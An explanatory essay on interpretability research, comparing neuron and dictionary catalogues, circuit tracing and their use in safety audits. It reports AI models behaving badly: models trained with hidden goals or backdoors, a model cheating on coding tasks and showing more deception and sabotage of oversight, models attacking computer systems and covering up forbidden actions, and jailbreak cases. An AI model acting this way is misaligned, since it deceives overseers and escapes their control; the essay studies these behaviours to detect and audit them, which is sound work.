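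The essay cites preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Across the whole model, that last group would be around 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata says in a footnote that the 90% depends on several choices. One is how weak an activation to count. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Another is what to count as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are separate. The result also depends on the tool. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activity was predicting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. In small samples, counting only strong activations, the share of poles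 that weren't arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%.

The 1.7% and the 90% measure different things. OpenAI's project scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activity, while the audits assessed whether a neuron had one main function. The rise from one figure to the other also reflects better tools and newer models.

Other researchers were divided. The news summary quotes Chris Potts of Stanford as calling the post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as finding it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This doesn't strictly contradict the 90% figure, because someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain nearly everything the network does with them.

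There is also a theoretical reason to be careful about applying the image results to language models. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) analyses the best code for a world in which only a few distinct things are present at once. If activations can't be negative, individual neurons in that code line up with individual things. But when there are too few neurons, the best code spreads each thing over many of them. An image classifier that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object may well have enough neurons, but a language model that has learned tens of streets in many parts of London has far more to represent.

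### How many neurons does one token need?

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, where each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

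For a model with a loss of 2.0 nats, a 2.9% increase is 0.058 nats. On the illustrative curve used earlier to convert loss into compute, that is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute. Keeping only the strongest neurons still does well compared with OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4. The dictionary lost the equivalent of nine tenths of the model's compute by replacing the activations at a single place, while the cut to the strongest neurons affected the experts in every layer at once.

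inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the *number* needed per token rose about twentyfold. It also rose in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models:

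| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, nearly as many as the 5,376 dimensions of its residual stream. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token in the one layer they covered. Reading the descriptions of all 286,000 neurons for a single token would take about 400 hours at five seconds each.

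Goodfire's own model looks better, though it is less sparse than the 92.2% figure implies. That figure covers only the chosen experts, but each layer also has a shared expert that is active on every token. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all 512 in the shared one, which is 18% of the total. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, or roughly 550 per layer. Over 40 layers, that makes about 22,000 neurons per token, far fewer than in the large dense models.

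But the router may explain part of the neurons' apparent specialisation. If it sends only computer code to an expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run that check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

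The study seriously challenges the idea that large models are simple to read neuron by neuron. It doesn't test whether 90% of poles have one main function, a question inneratom-ai plans to examine next. A model can need thousands of neurons per token even if each one is perfectly clear. It may also need far fewer for any one behaviour than for predicting every aspect of ordinary text.

### Do the descriptions predict anything?

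Tigges and colleagues tried to find out what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, was mainly for Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

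AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activity token by token from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, putting the simulated activity in place of the real activity recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored after removing the neuron.
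- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised the collected examples probably wouldn't help anyone beat them. The first is easier to achieve than it sounds, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject, so the test contains few near misses. And if the 5% error rate applies equally to both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, the description would produce about fifty false alarms for every correct prediction that the neuron fires.

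The simulation replaces neurons' activity with what their descriptions predict, which is closer to the test that matters for completeness. But Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from removing an individual neuron. If a model ran on simulated activity for all its neurons at once, the errors could build up, as they do when researchers use dictionaries at many layers.

Descriptions also work better for some models' neurons than for others'. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a model trained to use only a few neurons at a time with an ordinary model that has the same loss. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons in the sparse model from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples by whether the neuron was active or silent. It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over the ordinary model, which implies a score of about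 61% for the ordinary model. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, so agents might do much better on the same neurons, but a neuron that takes a particular tool to read is hardly readable in general.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. People want interpretability partly in order to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test text matters a great deal. The post lists kinds of text that Goodfire's methods should face, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models behave oddly, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

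This applies to dictionaries as much as to neurons. Neurons have one advantage, since a neuron that never fires in the researchers' sample is still on the list, whereas a dictionary would have no entry for it. But nobody would know how to describe that neuron.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions, including Transluce's, cover only what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read the added vectors with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

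One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". Its automated description doesn't mention John. So a useful catalogue of neurons would need to record at least what activates each neuron and how it affects the output.

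Shone and Dunlap revisited three objections to using neurons as the catalogue. The first was that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. A neuron may still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The second objection was that representations change from layer to layer, but a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

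The researchers found that the last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, is true. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so someone searching a neuron catalogue for a particular fact might find several entries that each cover part of it and none for the fact itself. The Sonnet dictionaries had the same difficulty with New York City, which they could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York State".

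### Neurons at work on safety problems

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given purpose, based on the text that made them fire, their descriptions and what they added to the residual stream. Choosing them this way required no training or labelled examples.

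The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore still the better choice for a developer who has such examples, but neurons could help when there are none yet. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

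Auditors also used neurons to find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Some of these models had *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely, or *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. The extra training had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, so the neurons that changed gave clues about the new behaviour, and auditors could find it from the weights.

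Neurons suit this comparison because neuron 2,760 in a layer is still neuron 2,760 after more training, whereas the features in two separately trained dictionaries would first have to be matched up. But the comparison needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour, so it won't reveal a behaviour that was already there. The hidden behaviours in this study were also ones that researchers had put in on purpose.

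Shone and Dunlap used the same approach and found a possible problem with *unlearning*, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material related to cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Those that generalised seemed to work much like a backdoor. Testing the models' answers could have missed this.

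### What a description of every neuron would leave out

Attention does a large part of a transformer's computation but has no neurons of this kind. A list of MLP neurons would therefore omit, for example, the attention heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide where to break a line.

Neurons also act together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier finding of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that implement base-10 addition. Someone could describe each of the 28 correctly without noticing that the model can add. Checking every combination of neurons is infeasible, since Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs alone.

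The paper therefore looks for groups, or *communities*, automatically. A community is necessary if switching it off substantially changes the model's prediction, and sufficient if the prediction largely survives switching off everything else in those layers' MLPs. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always on were enough to largely preserve a prediction across six layers. The median KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical, was 0.053. But many prompts remained unexplained. Some may involve computations that don't reduce to a few neurons, and in others the method may have missed the right group.

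Transluce had already shown that neurons can be a practical unit for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from the latents of sparse autoencoders. These studies have explained simple behaviours with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement and the intermediate steps of short chains of reasoning. None has explained anything comparable to deceiving a user over a long task, which would involve many tokens, a great deal of computation in the attention layers and probably many communities of neurons.

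### Changing the unit, or changing the model

Some researchers think the catalogue should list components of the network's weights instead of neurons or latents. *Parameter decomposition*, which researchers at Apollo Research proposed in 2025, splits the weights into components that add up to the originals, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A component can span several neurons and, in principle, include attention weights, so the method could cover some of what a neuron list leaves out. Unlike a neuron list, though, it requires a second round of training, and another run might give different components.

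Developers could also train models that are easier to read. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* describes networks in which training forces most of the weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace. *Sparse Transformer* instead limits the number of active neurons. The researchers examined 20 of its neurons and found a recognisable concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds, or the moral at the end of a story. Both constraints must be applied during training, so neither approach can make an existing frontier model more readable. A developer would have to be willing to build its next model that way.

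## Is it better to cover many features or to study a few in depth?

Whichever units a catalogue lists, a team has to decide how much effort to spend on each entry. A team that already has a dictionary and has $60,000 left could buy automatic labels for 12 million latents, at the half a cent per latent estimated earlier, or 600 hours of research at $100 an hour. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits behind one answer took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". At three hours per prompt, the team could study 200 prompts and would get about 50 useful explanations.

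So the choice is between 12 million one-line labels and about 50 partial explanations. Which is worth more depends on what the labels omit.

### What a short label omits

An automatic label usually summarises the text on which a latent fires most strongly, but a latent's weaker activity can matter too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A label based on its strongest examples would probably mention only synergy, yet the researchers counted the latent among those that represented Jordan when a model completed a sentence about the sport he plays.

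Labels also tend to miss a unit's causes and effects, because these can be far away in the text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured which earlier tokens made them fire. The eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. Effects were often distant too. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to predicting the next token was at an earlier token more than half the time. Anthropic researchers reported in May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, but a short label doesn't usually list those connections.

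People also mislabel latents. Ameisen and colleagues examined the latents that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of late 2024, uses for addition. There are only 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100, so they could plot each latent's activity on all of them. The plots exposed numerous errors in the labels they had written from text examples. They had taken one latent to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it detects that the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, an earlier step in the calculation. They expected labels to be much less reliable for something like refusal, where a model may have dozens of slightly different latents and nobody can list all the inputs.

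### How circuit tracing works

The addition study was part of Anthropic's work on *circuit tracing*, published in two papers in March 2025. The method is meant to show which units led a model to a particular output and how those units affected one another.

It starts with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, it takes in what an MLP receives and predicts what the MLP will output, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activity of that layer's latents, $a^{\ell}$, and the predicted MLP output, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, are

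$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Transcoders are trained much like autoencoders. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

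Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers. Its errors build up from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

So for each prompt they study, the researchers build a *local* replacement model that matches the original exactly. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt, and they fix the attention patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations at their original values. Attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

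With all of this fixed, latents affect one another linearly. Latent $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of latent $t$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of its connection to $t$. Suppose $t$ receives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from one latent, 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 from another, and 0.1 from an error. Its total input is then 0.6, so it fires if its threshold is below 0.6.

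These contributions are the edges of an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these values, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

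$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

They then keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The table shows how different pruning settings affect the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph still explains, with errors and pruned nodes counted as unexplained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
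|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read in a few minutes therefore leaves out much of even this one computation. The researchers simplify it further by grouping related latents by hand into *supernodes*. Finally, they change the activity of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. This check is essential because the replacement model can produce the same answer as the original through a different computation.

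### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital groups together activated latents that promote the word "Austin". The shorter route connected Dallas directly to Austin.

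After settling the labels and groupings, the team suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the latents for California. When they switched these on and suppressed the Texas latents in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

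The changed answers are the best evidence here. The effects on other latents are weaker evidence because the way the researchers apply a change guarantees some of them. The Sacramento result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The labels alone wouldn't have been enough to work this out. For example, one of the Texas latents fires on text about law and government in Texas, which has no obvious bearing on a question about Dallas.

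Tracing was also informative about a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. In ordinary text, one latent fired almost only on passages about a fictional study of these biases. But it fired on all 100 short prompts when they were laid out as a conversation with an AI assistant, and on only one when they were not. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias latents cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

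The same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. The bias latents contributed, but latents for ordinary cooking topics contributed more, so training had apparently also changed how the model handles recipes in general, making it more likely to add chocolate. Someone who searched the catalogue for "reward model bias" would have found only the smaller cause of the behaviour.

### Why most prompts yielded little

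Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples because the method had worked on them, and they estimate that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method fails, a common reason is that the relevant computation happens in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. For example, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how the model identified B as the right answer.

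Anthropic has since traced some behaviour through attention. In November 2025 its researchers reported a test of Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. Latents that detect harm were interacting with a refusal latent to reduce the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that refusal latent alone raised accuracy to 93%. Knowing this about the latent is much more useful than knowing that it "fires on refusals", but it took a separate investigation of one narrow behaviour to find out.

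Missing entries are another cause of failure. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what caused the refusal. They needed better coverage to study this case in depth. The prompt was an attempted jailbreak, the sort of input that safety researchers most want to understand.

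Larger dictionaries miss fewer features but can make circuits harder to trace. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. The latents became more specific as the transcoders grew. The researchers also changed a latent's activity in both the original model and the local replacement model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, and the divergence seemed slightly worse for larger transcoders. A team that wants to trace circuits may therefore prefer a smaller dictionary than a team that wants a long list of features.

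### What automation has changed since 2025

Much of the human time went into labelling and grouping latents, which language models can now do cheaply. Anthropic released its tracing code for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used it to make attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and had GPT-5 mini label the latents and sort them into supernodes. They say this step can take a researcher one to two hours. Automating it cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 nodes.

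They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the right latents were in the graph but the language model hadn't grouped them. Suppressing the identified groups made the correct answer less likely, so those groups contributed to the computation. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

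ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, automates more of the process. It builds graphs from neurons and groups the neurons by the earlier tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect. Language models then describe each group and predict its activity from the description. For eight groups in the state-capital task, machine-written descriptions of what drives a group did about as well as human ones (an average correlation of 0.77 with the true values, against 0.78). Machine-written descriptions of a group's effects on the output did better than human ones (0.81 against 0.65). ADAG also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice, and changing their activity could steer the model.

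AI agents can go further and design their own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found its agent competitive with human experts on six published circuit analyses. But it warns against judging agents by whether they reproduce published results, partly because a language model may have memorised the published explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) mentions the same risk and introduces a benchmark for explaining circuits, because finding them is now largely automatic but explaining them still mostly requires people.

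### Google DeepMind, Leo Gao and Anthropic

While this work was making it easier to study features in depth, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from trying to understand whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. They say the team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, chooses the ones that best suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment. The team had also got poor results from using dictionaries on practical tasks.

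Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He described a study of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He said that aiming for near-complete understanding had been no use at all, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked. This is good evidence that researchers can deal with a known behaviour without understanding most of the model. It is little evidence that they can do the same for unknown behaviours, because the researchers had to know what they were looking for to pick the two prompts.

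Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary study, argued the opposite the same month in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's first reason is that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model that is scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims) may act just like an honest one. Gao compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once, while adding print statements to a program reveals only a little at a time. The second reason is that future models will probably differ a lot from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

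Gao also thinks the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's weight-sparse models do tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. But these models are small and were trained specially to be readable. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

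One commenter on the post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would also require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter added that if the project aims only for more confidence than simpler methods allow, it isn't clear what makes it "ambitious". Another commenter thought the work could produce useful results given ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, and that it might be more reliable than simpler tools if models learn to hide their reasoning from those tools.

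Some evidence supports Gao's claim that knowledge carries over between models. Researchers have found similar two-step circuits for state capitals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, which come from three different companies. But all three are transformers from the same period, and the task is simple. A better test would be whether a mechanism traced in one of these models predicts how a 2026 reasoning model behaves.

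Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year after Google DeepMind's did. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models completely, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to investigate why.

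These reasons concern what is urgent and don't show that complete decomposition is impossible. Investigating an incident is also in-depth study, since it means working out why one model did one thing. But the incident now determines what the team studies, and the team can use any tool that answers the question, including newer ones that translate activations into text.

### Which is the better use of the money?

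The main reason to cover many features is that doing so might reveal dangers nobody has thought of. This argument would be much stronger if people searching a catalogue regularly found harmful behaviours that they hadn't suspected and that targeted tools had missed. The case for depth would be stronger if explanations traced on a few prompts regularly predicted behaviour on new prompts when feature labels didn't. The harm-pressure study and the chocolate example are some evidence that such explanations can do this, but each is a single case, and the method behind them fails more often than it succeeds.

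Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by training several models with different hidden behaviours and giving two teams the same budget to find them. One team would label as many latents as it could, and the other would trace circuits on prompts of its choice. Neither team would know what to look for. The method used by the team that found more of the behaviours would have the stronger case for the next $60,000, at least for finding similar behaviours.

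Patel and colleagues tried a cheap form of open-ended search. They made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, annotated them automatically and had GPT-5.4 choose the most interesting. At about 5 cents each, the annotation would have cost around $50. The researchers looked at ten of the graphs GPT-5.4 chose and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", with no mention of water, yet latents for rivers were active. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had probably planned ahead, which nobody had set out to test. But people never looked at the other 990 graphs, so GPT-5.4's selection limited what they could find.

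Cheap agents make the trade-off much less severe. At 60 cents per graph, the $60,000 from the start of this comparison would pay for agents to annotate 100,000 of the larger graphs, compared with about 200 by hand. It makes sense to use short labels to decide where to look, have agents trace the computation there, and reserve people's time for checking the most important explanations. Checking could become the new bottleneck, because an agent's explanation may be fluent but wrong.

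*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, notes that current tools for reading activations have not yet given interpretability agents clear gains. Agents also can't recover what the dictionary has missed. On the scrambled request for password-stealing software, they would run into the same error nodes as the researchers and would need a better dictionary or a different tool to get further.

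## Which safety questions have partial catalogues helped to answer?

A catalogue can lack most of a model's features and still contain the few that matter for a particular question. Since early 2025, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have used partial catalogues to investigate hidden goals, side effects of training and misbehaviour by AI agents.

| Question | How researchers use the catalogue | What it has to contain |
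|---|---|---|
| Is this concept active here? | Choose latents for the concept and check where they fire | A latent for the concept |
| What changed between two versions of a model? | Run both versions on the same text and rank latents by the change in their activity | A latent that the change affected |
| What drove this behaviour? | Find latents that were active beforehand, change their activity and check whether the behaviour changes | A latent for one of the causes |
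| What unexpected pattern lies in this data? | Look at which latents fire, without choosing a concept first | A latent for the pattern, with a description clear enough to notice |

A partial catalogue often offers several chances to detect a behaviour, because most behaviours involve more than one feature. Suppose a catalogue contains 40% of a model's features, and any one of five features would be enough to reveal a behaviour. The chance that it contains at least one of the five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. This assumes that features are missing independently of one another. Rare features tend to be missing together, so the chance could be much lower for an unusual behaviour.

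Even when a catalogue contains the relevant latent, that latent may fire during a behaviour without influencing it, so the better studies also intervene on it. Researchers might also have learned the same thing with less work, for example by reading what the model wrote.

### Finding a planted goal

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of a blind auditing game. It used the model from Lindsey and colleagues' chocolate soup example, which had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models. Training had taught the model about supposed biases, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited the biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

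Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data.

It makes sense that a dictionary would help here, since the latent for reward-model biases also fired in conversations on other subjects. An auditor who noticed this would have a good clue to the objective without first having to guess it.

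But it's hard to tell how much the dictionary contributed. The three successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the supposed biases, so a text search could lead to the same answer. No team had the dictionary without the training data. Luck could also explain some of the result, since there were only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the prompt-only team. The link between the latents and the behaviour is better supported, because Lindsey and colleagues confirmed it by suppressing the latents.

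Auditors are now often AI agents, which need a dictionary's output reduced to an amount they can read. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well agents find hidden behaviours in models, and one of its tools gives the agent latents from a Goodfire dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. The tool runs the model under investigation on 50 fixed prompts and takes the 50 strongest latents at each token, which would produce 250,000 entries if each prompt had 100 tokens. A smaller language model therefore removes latents for syntax and other low-level details, and drops tokens whose latents have no coherent theme. The agent can't choose the prompts, so the tool will give it little help with a behaviour that doesn't show up in the latents for any of them.

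### What changed when GPT-4o learned from bad advice?

Dictionaries are easier to evaluate when researchers can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison at OpenAI to explain emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained the model further on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, and it started to behave badly on others. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

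The team had a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o's middle layer. To find the ones involved, they used a method called *model diffing*:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated the change in each latent's average activity.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
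3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it would misbehave, and subtracted the most promising ones in the retrained models to see whether they would stop.
4. They read the texts on which the most effective latents fired most strongly.

This left ten latents. The most effective had the tenth-largest increase in activity, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. It fires on the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text and on role-play jailbreaks in chats. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

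Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that further training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This explains how training on bad advice about cars could lead a model to suggest bank robbery. The interventions support this explanation in both directions but don't establish all of it. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, so no single latent accounts for all the misbehaviour.

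The latent was also more sensitive than the behavioural test. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

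An early-warning system would need to pick out these latents without prior knowledge of the misbehaviour. When the team repeated the ranking using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. This is encouraging, because a person can read 100 descriptions in a few minutes. But the steering tests needed a known behaviour to measure. The retraining was also short and narrow, which probably made its effects stand out more than those of a full training run.

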